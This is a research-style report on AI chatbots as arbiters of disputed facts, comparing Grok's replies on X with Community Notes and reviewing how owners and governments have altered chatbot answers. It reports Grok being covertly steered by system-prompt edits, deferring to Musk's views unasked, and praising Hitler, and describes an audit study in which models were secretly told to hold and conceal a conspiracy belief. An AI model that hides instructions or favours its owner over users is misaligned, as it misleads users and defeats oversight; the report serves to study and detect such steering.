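Pew's 51% seems to show a narrow majority for government restrictions, but a January 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026) seems to show a clear majority against them. Respondents were asked whether they worried more about disinformation or about the federal government choosing which news and information to allow. 38% chose disinformation, and the share choosing the government was close to the 56% of a year earlier.

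The dates don't explain this difference. Napolitan had asked the same question in January 2025, a few weeks before Pew's survey, and 37% chose disinformation. Pew surveyed all adults rather than only registered voters, but that doesn't explain the difference either. About 75% of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said they were registered to vote. If only 37% of registered voters wanted restrictions, 93% of other adults would have to want them for the total to reach 51%, which is hard to believe.

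The remaining explanation is the wording. Pew's question describes the information as false, so respondents only have to decide whether the government should act. Napolitan's question describes the government deciding what to allow, which reminds people that it could make mistakes or abuse the power. Napolitan also asked about worries rather than policies, and a person can want the government to restrict dangerous lies about vaccines while worrying even more about how it would choose them. Napolitan News Service found that 74% of Democrats worried more about the government, while 58% told Pew that they wanted restrictions. Unless opinions changed a great deal in the year between the surveys, at least 32% of Democrats hold both views.

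Questions about AI could produce the same contradiction. Far more people would probably say yes to "Should platforms remove false posts?" than to "Should an AI decide which posts you may read?", even though a platform that used an AI arbiter to remove posts would be doing both. Answers can also change when the wording stays the same. In January 2026, 38% of Republicans worried more about the government than about disinformation, but by late April 52% did, according to Napolitan News Service.

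### Trusting AI and losing to it

None of these polls asked people to accept a verdict that went against them. Ben could sincerely say he trusts AI, then change his mind as soon as it rules that the car never touched the agent. People also misjudge their own partisanship or are unwilling to admit it. In the AP-NORC poll, 69% said they rely more on facts than on values when thinking about policing and criminal justice, and only 12% said they would be very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically. Yet Republicans and Democrats who had seen video of the Minneapolis shooting gave almost opposite answers about whether it was justified.

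Surveys may underestimate acceptance too. Very few Americans say that an AI's verification would convince them, but conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. The survey question mentioned only verification, whereas the AI in the experiment gave reasons. People say they value explanations, with 71% telling AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for factual information to explain how it was gathered. Polls about "AI" also don't specify whose AI it is, and Americans' reactions to a verdict split by party when they learned that it came from Grok.

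Some people may not want an arbiter because they don't think facts are the problem. AP-NORC asked whether political division among Americans comes more from relying on different facts or from different beliefs about how to address the country's problems. Different beliefs were the main cause for 54% of respondents, and different facts for 43%. Among Democrats, 52% blamed different facts, compared with 36% of Republicans.

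A better survey would test whether people still want an AI to settle a dispute when it rules against them. Pollsters could ask people what they believe about a disputed video, then ask half of them whether they would let an AI settle the matter. The other half would answer the same question after learning that the AI had ruled against them. If support were much lower in the second group, much of the trust people report would depend on their expecting the AI to agree with them.

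## Records of use on X: Grok's answers and Community Notes

People on X have been asking Grok to rule on one another's posts since March 2025, when X first let them tag it in a reply. They pick the disputes themselves and ask in public, often in the middle of an argument, so their posts are a direct record of behaviour that people can only describe in surveys. In the first six months, "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 tens of thousands of users a day were asking it for fact-checks. Many of the posts they asked about could also be corrected through Community Notes, so the two can be compared.

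### Who asks Grok, and about what

Most people who tag Grok are not asking for a verdict. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging it in the last week of August 2025, a busy week in which Grok's account had released a popular advert. Users asked it to name songs, plan parties and manage fantasy football teams. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months. Three studies give quite different figures for how many requests were fact-checks.

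| Study | What it covers | Share that were fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Grok and Perplexity, February–September 2025 | 7.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | Grok in all languages, March–May 2025 | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | Grok in English, August–November 2025 | 21.7% |

The studies sorted requests differently. For example, Mei and colleagues let one exchange count under several categories, while Bobek and colleagues gave each request a single purpose. Even the lowest figure amounts to well over a million requests.

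The fact-checking requests that Renault and colleagues counted were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, but supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats. This suggests that some Republicans used an AI to check claims from their own side, or in the hope of hearing that those claims were true, and not only to catch out Democrats. Users may also simply have seen more posts by Republicans.

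Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, but they collected only a sample of Grok's replies, so someone who asked it ten questions could easily appear in the data once. The figure therefore doesn't establish that hardly anyone gave Grok the kind of trial Dana would need before trusting it. Comparing users who appeared once with those who appeared several times is more informative. The repeat users were more likely to be debating (18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3%) and less likely to be checking a claim (15% compared with 20.2%).

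### Asking in order to win

Half of the requests that Mei and colleagues studied came deep in a conversation, after other people had replied to one another. Fact-checks and debates were more common at that point than at the start of a thread. In 18.9% of all exchanges, the user wanted support for an argument. Some of these users began with phrases like "isn't it the case that", which made the answer they hoped for fairly clear. One user kept asking for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to build an argument.

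Unver (2026) argues in *AI Fact-Checking as a Rhetorical Weapon* that people on Turkish Twitter use Grok's fact-checks against opponents in arguments rather than to update their beliefs. The published summary of his talk has no figures, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is.

In *'Grok, is this true?'*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) read 525 replies that called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. Only 12.8% were attempts to learn something. Another 30.7% attacked a politician's morals or stereotyped a political camp, for example by asking Grok to name the most dishonest politician in Portugal. The largest group, 47.2%, was innuendo. A typical reply asked how a party leader could still win so many votes "after all the revelations".

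These figures probably exaggerate how rare sincere questions are. Paisana and colleagues inferred what people wanted largely from their tone, so an angry voter who wanted to know something would tend to count as an attacker. Replies to politicians are also unusually hostile. The results depended on the politician too, with attempts to learn something making up 24.4% of the requests under posts by the right-wing populist André Ventura but only 4.5% under posts by Mariana Mortágua, on the far left.

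Wack and Warren looked at a wider range of posts from early 2026. Every request in their sample contained a plain phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", and an AI model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or not real questions. On X as a whole, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of people who ask for a verdict mainly want something to use against an opponent.

However, Grok may still contradict a person who asks in bad faith. Mei and colleagues saw users turn against Grok when it contradicted them, and 13.5% of exchanges involved a debate with Grok itself. Grok often held its position, with phrases like "I stand by the facts", and the researchers saw little of the flattery common in private chats. It apologised and changed its answer when it found that it had made a mistake. Some users called it a mouthpiece for Musk, and others accused it of serving the left or the mainstream media.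 These reactions don't look like acceptance, but users who quietly agreed with Grok had no reason to post about it.

Correcting someone through Grok may draw fewer personal attacks than correcting them directly. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections on five heated topics, half made through Grok and half made directly by users. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack, and none of those made through Grok had. Caramancion did not assign users to a method, so those who called on Grok may have been calmer to begin with. Fewer people may also have seen Grok's replies.

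### A verdict that few people see

Few people see most of Grok's answers. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views, and Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 after two days. The posts that started the conversations in Mei and colleagues' study had a median of 39,304 views when they were collected, about 2,000 times as many. People usually called on Grok hours after the original post, far down in the replies, when most readers had left the conversation.

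Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts also got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by human users in the same conversation. A reply from Grok may end some exchanges because people accept it, or because they see no point in arguing with a machine, but the counts don't show which.

A small audience limits the damage from any one mistake and equally limits the benefit of a correct reply. Mantzarlis writes that Grok confidently spread false information about the attack at Bondi Beach, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran. Most such replies would have reached only the person asking and a few others in the thread. But if a false post has 40,000 views and Grok's correction has 20, the correction might settle an argument between two users and will do almost nothing for everyone else who saw the post.

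### How Community Notes decides what to show

To join Community Notes, users need a verified phone number, at least six months on X and a clean record. They begin by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and must earn the right to write their own.

In the pilot version, X showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve of notes from their own side, so a large camp could win by numbers alone. X therefore began to require agreement between raters who usually disagree, using what it calls a bridging algorithm. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out its central formula, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

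predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean is the same for everyone. Leniency accounts for people who call nearly everything helpful. The program works out each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about their politics, so people who usually like the same notes end up close together on a single scale. It chooses the values that best fit all the ratings at once. X shows a note if its quality is above a threshold and it meets further conditions. The threshold was 0.40 for a long time, though Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that X keeps changing the details.

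A simplified case shows what the formula does. Suppose the overall mean is 0.45, everyone is equally lenient, and a rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. There are two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a quality of 0.05 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit the ratings exactly:

- first camp: 0.45 + 0.05 + (1 × 0.5) = 1
- second camp: 0.45 + 0.05 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

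The note's quality of 0.05 is far below 0.40, so it stays hidden. If both camps rate a note 0.9 on average, its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.45, so X shows it.

Averaging the ratings would give the same results if the two camps were equal in size, so the formula matters only when they are unequal. Suppose 900 people in the first camp rate a note 1 and 100 people in the second rate it 0. The plain average is 0.9, as high as for the note that both camps liked. But the same two equations hold, so the note's quality is still about 0.05. The larger camp can't get the note displayed by recruiting more like-minded raters.

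The program is also designed to favor viewpoint as the explanation for ratings. When it fits the formula, it penalizes large values for quality five times as heavily as large values for viewpoint. A note therefore gets a high quality score only if its supporters' viewpoints do not easily explain its support.

The rule treats disputed facts differently from Stray's standard of equal approval, which favoured the evasive answer about Renee Good over the accurate one in the invented survey. If the two answers were rated as notes, with approval counting as a rating of 1, the accurate answer (approved by 80% of one party and 40% of the other) would score higher than the evasive one (55% of each), with a quality of 0.15 against 0.10. X would show neither, so Community Notes would not reward vagueness in this case, but it would also leave readers without a note.

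X shows no Community Note on most posts for which somebody has written one. Of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, from late 2022 to mid-2024, X displayed 10%. It later withdrew 30.2% of those as more ratings came in, which left about 7% of all notes on display. Once a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its author gave it more support and people who usually disagreed voted it down. X was more likely to withdraw notes on posts about politics or health and on posts by influential users.

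Raters can make accurate notes disappear as well as wrong ones. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations in which even a small fraction of poor raters kept helpful notes from appearing. They also cite a report that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Raters can also work together to exploit the system. Mantzarlis says that Indicator's tracker of the posts people most often ask Grok about has helped expose one successful attempt to subvert the ratings.

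There is some evidence that people accept notes once they appear. Mohammadi and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred notes that gave context over plain misinformation flags, and in which people were more likely to delete their posts after the posts received a note. Someone who deletes a post has acted on the verdict, even if they privately disagree with it. But replies became angrier after a note appeared, especially on political subjects. The anger could have been directed at the note or at the person who posted something misleading.

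### The same posts under both systems

Wack and Warren studied Grok requests and Community Notes on the same posts. They drew a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used a few standard phrases, for a total of 47,899 requests. After they removed posts that had disappeared and posts that were themselves replies, 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts remained. They looked up every Community Note on those posts in data that X released in October.

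Grok called 51.4% of posts true, counting only the 19,042 on which it gave a true or false verdict. An AI model, Claude, read Grok's replies and recorded the verdicts. The share hardly changed when Wack and Warren counted only sincere requests (53.2%), and it was similar for most subjects, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. It fell to 46.9% when they counted every request separately, because false posts attracted more requests than true ones.

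The 51.4% depends on Grok's own judgement. If Grok were right only 80% of the time, on true and false posts alike, the real share of true posts would still be about 52%. The figure would be badly wrong only if Grok misjudged true posts much more often than false ones, or the reverse. Wack and Warren corrected for this, using Perplexity's judgements as the standard, and got 50.2% for individual requests.

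So about half the time, people were doubting something true. Community Notes could not have helped them, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. X allowed such notes to earn a rating status until March 2022, then paused those ratings because raters often said the posts didn't need a note. It has since restored some statuses, but not the one a note needs to appear. Wack and Warren found the filter that blocks these notes in X's public code in August 2026. X says it plans to lift the restriction.

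Contributors still wrote 2,981 of these notes on the questioned posts, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts. Raters marked them helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. These raw percentages don't show how many of the notes would have satisfied both camps, but they suggest that the old complaint about unnecessary notes is a weak reason to keep blocking them.

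Community Notes were also scarce. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, but X was displaying one on only 3.3%. The true share may be slightly higher, since users tend to delete posts that have notes and Wack and Warren had to exclude deleted posts. Bobek and colleagues found even lower rates in spring 2025. X had displayed a note on about 0.9% of the posts they studied, and on 2.2% of those that users had asked Grok to verify.

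The figures differ by subject in a way that fits the bridging rule. Contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of the questioned posts about politics and government, one of the highest rates, but X displayed notes on only 2.7%. X therefore displayed a note on about 13% of the political posts for which contributors had written one, the lowest share for any of the ten named subjects, compared with about 34% for technology. Part of the gap could come from notes confirming that a post was accurate, which could never appear. But raters are also more likely to split into camps over politics, and the rule is designed to hold back notes when they do.

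A post may have no note because it is accurate, because nobody has looked at it, or because contributors wrote a good correction and then disagreed about it, and a reader can't tell which. Grok usually gives a clear answer. Of the questioned posts for which Wack and Warren recovered a reply, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%.

Readers can rarely check Grok's answers. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Someone who already trusts Grok may not mind, but Dana, who suspects it of favouring Ben, needs something she can look up for herself.

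Grok and Community Notes usually agreed on the posts they both judged. According to Wack and Warren's figures, roughly 800 posts had both a displayed note and a true or false verdict from Grok, and Grok called about 650 of them, or four in five, false. It could seldom have copied the note, because only 5.7% of the displayed notes had appeared before the first request to Grok. On the 152 posts that Grok called true, more than a third of the notes accepted the central claim but objected to something else, such as how the author had framed it. Most of the rest, 98 notes, called the central claim false.

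This is encouraging evidence about Grok's accuracy, since people who usually disagree had approved the notes. But these are only the cases where raters could agree, so we learn little from them about how Grok does on posts that split the raters, where an arbiter would be most useful.

### Notes that an AI writes and people approve

X has also tried to combine the two approaches. Since 2025, it has let outside developers run AI bots that write Community Notes. Only human contributors can rate these notes, and X applies the same bridging rule to them as to notes written by people.

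Human raters have found AI-written notes helpful about as often as notes written by people, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Results vary by bot because each developer decides how its bot researches and writes. Similar ratings are a good result for the bots, given how quickly they can produce notes. But these ratings don't show that the notes are equally accurate, since raters may miss an error in a well-written note.

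The older figures give a rough idea of how much time AI writers could save. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, the median first note came 10 hours after the post, and the median first note that raters found helpful came after 21 hours. This suggests that writing accounts for about half the delay, though the two medians come from different sets of posts. A bot that wrote its note immediately could remove most of the first 10 hours, but people would still need time to rate it.

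AI could make a bigger difference by increasing the number of notes. Contributors had written a note calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the questioned posts that Grok judged false. X displayed at least one such note on 27.5% of those posts, so only 7.0% of the apparently false posts had a visible correction. If bots wrote a note on every apparently false post, and raters treated those notes as they treat contributors' notes, that share would almost quadruple to 27.5%.

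That is probably too optimistic. Contributors tend to choose popular posts, which attract raters, and notes on many of the posts they ignored may never get enough ratings. Only 1.2% of the least-liked fifth of questioned posts had a note, compared with 34.4% of the most-liked fifth. The bots would also give raters far more to read. More importantly, nearly three-quarters of the apparently false posts would still have no visible note, because writing more notes doesn't make the two camps agree.

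### Speed and agreement

Grok and Community Notes fail in different ways, as the figures for early 2026 and the autumn before it show.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| How often people get something | It answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it | X displayed a note on 3.3% of questioned posts |
| Typical wait after someone asks Grok | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours, if a note appears |
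| Who sees it | Usually a few dozen people | Everyone who sees the post |
| Can it confirm a true post? | Yes | No |
| Who must agree | Nobody | Raters who usually disagree |

Mei and colleagues' 62% response rate is lower than Grok's reputation for answering everyone would suggest. Some posts that tag Grok may not need an answer, and Wack and Warren mention that X now restricts replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Grok has also become faster. In spring 2025, its median response took 2.68 minutes.

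A wait of several hours matters because posts on X reach most of their audience quickly. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Grok can answer while people are still arguing, but they often ask it late. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, the median request to verify a post came six hours after the post.

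Community Notes is slower than Grok because it shows a note only after people from different camps have rated it helpful. Readers know this, so Dana may take a note more seriously than an answer from a chatbot she suspects of bias. However, the raters are volunteers, and few of them have publicly defended the post that the note corrects. Their agreement is better evidence of acceptance than exists for Grok's answers, but it doesn't show that the person who lost the argument was convinced. It also doesn't prove that the note is right, since both camps can share a mistake.

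The strict rule that a Community Note needs cross-party agreement also makes sense because a note changes how a post looks to everyone, including readers who never asked for a ruling. Grok's reply answers one person's question, and most people would get no answer if every reply needed the same agreement. But if Grok could attach its verdict to every post without that agreement, thousands of people would see its mistakes instead of dozens.

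Grok and Community Notes could each make more use of the other. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to receive a helpful note, which suggests that contributors were not using those requests to decide what to check. They propose passing the requests on to contributors, which would direct them to posts that people already doubt. They also propose having Grok mention any existing note in its reply, which would give sceptical readers something besides Grok's answer to rely on, at least on the few posts that have a note.

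Outsiders can also check Community Notes much more thoroughly than Grok's answers. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so Wack and Warren could identify the exact rule that keeps confirming notes from appearing. Nobody outside xAI can trace one of Grok's verdicts in the same way.

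## Cases in which an owner or a government changed what an AI says

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing an AI's answers, because both its answers and Elon Musk's complaints about them are public. Its political answers changed several times in 2025, sometimes because of a deliberate edit and sometimes, according to xAI, because of a mistake.

### Grok in 2025

In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users noticed because they saw the instruction to do this mentioned in the reasoning displayed with Grok's answers. xAI said that an employee had edited the system prompt without permission. The edit protected two people and changed almost none of Grok's other verdicts, so a general test of accuracy would probably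 have missed it.

On 14 May, Grok started telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in threads about unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up there, has made similar claims. In a statement reprinted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised edit had bypassed its review process and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and that xAI did not at first make clear whether the same edit was responsible.

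xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also said it would stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims to Grok's system prompt, which anyone could read because the company had promised to publish it. Musk had earlier criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that after the change Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies that evening.

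In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to Grok's published instructions and the material it draws on. xAI instead blamed a code update on the night of 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk added that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Outsiders could not test xAI's explanation because they had never seen the old code, which xAI deleted.

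Grok also insulted Turkey's President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content, eWeek reports.

xAI released Grok 4 the same week. When users asked for its opinion on contested subjects, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, they could see it searching for what Musk had said. No instruction told it to do this. In xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked up the company's or Musk's position. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" instead. An arbiter may therefore defer to its owner even if nobody has asked it to.

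In another case, Musk openly intervened after a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". He promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates", which is Musk's view.

### How far Grok's answers moved

The New York Times tried to measure the combined effect of these edits. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion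 and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with Grok's system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced by Maginative. He expected the next model to be much better. He had also invited X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which he described as politically incorrect but true, in a post that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists among its sources. If xAI changes Grok through training, the change may not appear in the system prompt.

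A 2026 experiment suggests that Grok has changed since then. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six companies' systems. The users were identical except for their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking about a political subject. On abortion, the older Grok 3 moved towards each user's views, whether liberal or conservative. The newer Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. It also favoured conservative users' views on gun control, which they had not mentioned.

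Timoneda points out that a single score for average bias would have missed this change. The experiment can't show whether xAI intended the change. Both the experiment and the Times measured political positions, so neither result shows how many of Grok's verdicts on factual claims have changed.

### What the US government demands of the AI it buys

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate the chatbots that companies offer the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

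- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis. It must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

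The first principle would suit any arbiter. The second is harder to apply evenly, because the only dogma it names is one that Trump's opponents are accused of holding. The order's concern had some basis. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi soldiers, because Google had told it to add diversity. But the order also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. Whether police stop black drivers more often than white drivers who behave the same way is a question of fact, and a company afraid of losing a contract might prefer its model to be vague about it.

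xAI could argue that its instruction to assume that the media are biased met the rule's exception for judgements that users can see, because the instruction was public on GitHub. xAI would still have to explain how such an instruction made Grok nonpartisan.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued purchasing rules to carry out the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the second principle. Agencies must ask a seller for its acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the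 guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, struggled to put these principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied, while its June draft simply required contractors to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Companies objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). One industry group said that contractors who resell someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality, and others found the phrase "unbiased AI principles" vague.

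The final clause mostly dropped that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may test the model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

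Critics disagree about whether these rules are too strong or too weak. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that the rules let sellers evaluate themselves and leave most existing contracts unexamined. Her main example is Grok, which a coalition including her own organisation complained was neither objective nor neutral, citing its remarks about South Africa and the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of Grok anyway, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

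Both criticisms could be right. A rule that officials rarely enforce, but could enforce at any time for reasons they choose, gives companies a motive to avoid annoying the administration. It is unclear whether any company has changed a factual answer for that reason. Companies often build public and government products on the same model, so a change made for the government could also reach the public.

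### What China demands of every public chatbot

China regulates what chatbots tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that encourages people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The same article of the Measures requires companies to make their models' output more accurate and reliable. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

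A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. Each company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the testers pick. A second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those questions. A company must therefore make its chatbot give acceptable answers about politics rather than just avoid the subject.

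The app for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese chatbot, refused to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. On some sensitive subjects, it began an answer and then deleted it, which suggests that a separate filter overrode the model.

In the United States, the government sets conditions as a customer, and officials have to argue that they want neutrality. China's rules openly put political limits on accuracy. This openness makes the slant easier to handle in one respect, because users who know the rules know which answers to doubt. But people in China can't easily compare those answers with ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT is not available there.

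### Is an arbiter easy to capture?

One could take these cases as proof that controlling what an AI says is easy. A single employee changed what Grok said about South Africa, and within about a day Musk got it to give a new answer about the greatest threat to the West.

Grok kept contradicting Musk's side, which is hard to explain if an owner can easily steer an AI's answers. It rejected Trump's account of Renee Good's death, and it rated posts by Republicans false more often than posts by Democrats. Musk complained for months, and the boldest attempts to steer Grok failed publicly and led xAI to withdraw them within days.

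The Argument's explanation is instead that the text used to train these models leans towards liberal values and that later adjustments can't easily override this. It cites one analysis in which Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning, slightly more so than Claude. The columnist Richard Hanania goes further, arguing in Hanania (2026) that a model good at coding and reasoning can't also accept Musk's whole view of politics, because there are limits to what a system can believe and remain intelligent. He also expects customers to prefer a useful model to a partisan one. The $500 "Freedom Phone" that conservative influencers promoted was a rebranded Chinese handset that normally sold for $119.

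*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini with the same questions, and both leaned towards treating climate change as urgent, Grok slightly less so. Timoneda likewise found that most systems kept to their positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics, although Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

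But the resistance theory doesn't explain the answer about fertility, the rightward move on economic questions or the newer Grok's treatment of liberals. China is an even harder case for it, because DeepSeek's models are good at mathematics and programming and the company can still keep its app from discussing Tiananmen. People are also more likely to notice steering that fails. The MechaHitler episode became widely known, but an edit that slightly changed the verdicts on one senator might never be noticed.

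A model that Musk fails to steer may still be inaccurate, because it may keep whatever lean its training text has.

The cases suggest that an owner can easily change one answer but not a model's whole outlook. Broad instructions, such as the one about politically incorrect claims, had effects that xAI did not want. Narrow ones produced the intended answers, though the South African one worked so clumsily that everyone noticed. This is a problem for an AI arbiter because a dispute usually depends on a few particular answers. An owner who wanted to win the argument about Renee Good could tell even a model that isn't conservative to ignore certain witnesses, much as Grok ignored certain sources in February.

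### What each safeguard would have caught

The easiest safeguard is to publish the system prompt with a dated log of every change and who approved it. This would have revealed the February and May edits if the published prompt had been the one in use. Publication did reveal the July lines about the media, but xAI left them in place until after Grok had praised Hitler. It could not have revealed the old instructions elsewhere in the code, or explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when no instruction told it to.

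Outside audits don't depend on the company's word. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe one that needs only a chatbot's answers:

1. The auditor asks a set of open-ended political questions many times, and repeats them later.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are.
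3. The software shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times and measures the similarity again.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

In a trial based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test detected all 37 changes and gave no false positives in the 13 comparisons where nothing had changed. In another trial, the researchers secretly told three models to believe a conspiracy theory and not mention it, then asked only general political questions. The test missed one of 186 such changes.

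Running the test all year would be harder. An auditor who tested every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm a year. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem, which a stricter threshold would reduce. Grok's answers also change with the news it finds, so an auditor would do better to ask about old disputes. The test can detect that answers have changed but not whether they got worse.

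The same method, first developed to check whether a service runs a particular system prompt, could make published prompts more trustworthy. An auditor could give xAI's published prompt to the same model through the developer interface and compare its answers with those of the bot on X. If the answers differed clearly, something other than the published prompt would be affecting the bot.

Several competing arbiters would help users directly. Anyone puzzled by Grok's answers in May could have asked Perplexity, which xAI's employees can't edit.

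| Case | Published prompt and change log | Repeated outside tests | Asking a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Yes, if the published prompt was the real one | Only with questions about those two men | Yes |
| "White genocide", May 2025 | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but users noticed first | Yes |
| Old instructions restored, July 2025 | No | Yes, if testing was frequent enough | Yes |
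| Grok 4 looking up Musk's views | No | Only by comparison with an earlier model | Probably |
| Grok 4.3 favouring conservative users | Not if it came from training | Yes, with users of different politics | Yes |
| China's rules | No | Yes, by comparison with foreign models | Yes, where people can reach one |

Competing chatbots are a weaker check on governments than on owners. Musk controls one chatbot, but several large American AI companies sell to the same federal government and face similar contract terms. If they all softened an answer to keep their contracts, a user who compared their chatbots would find that they agreed. Models from other countries would be more useful, if their governments had no interest in the question.

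Nearly all these checks also come too late for people who have already read the answer. The GSA's clause gives a contractor seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, but the instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts were live for only 16 hours. Catching those instructions in time would have required testing the update before release. xAI had promised in May to review every change to the prompt, but it said the July failure came from a different part of the code.

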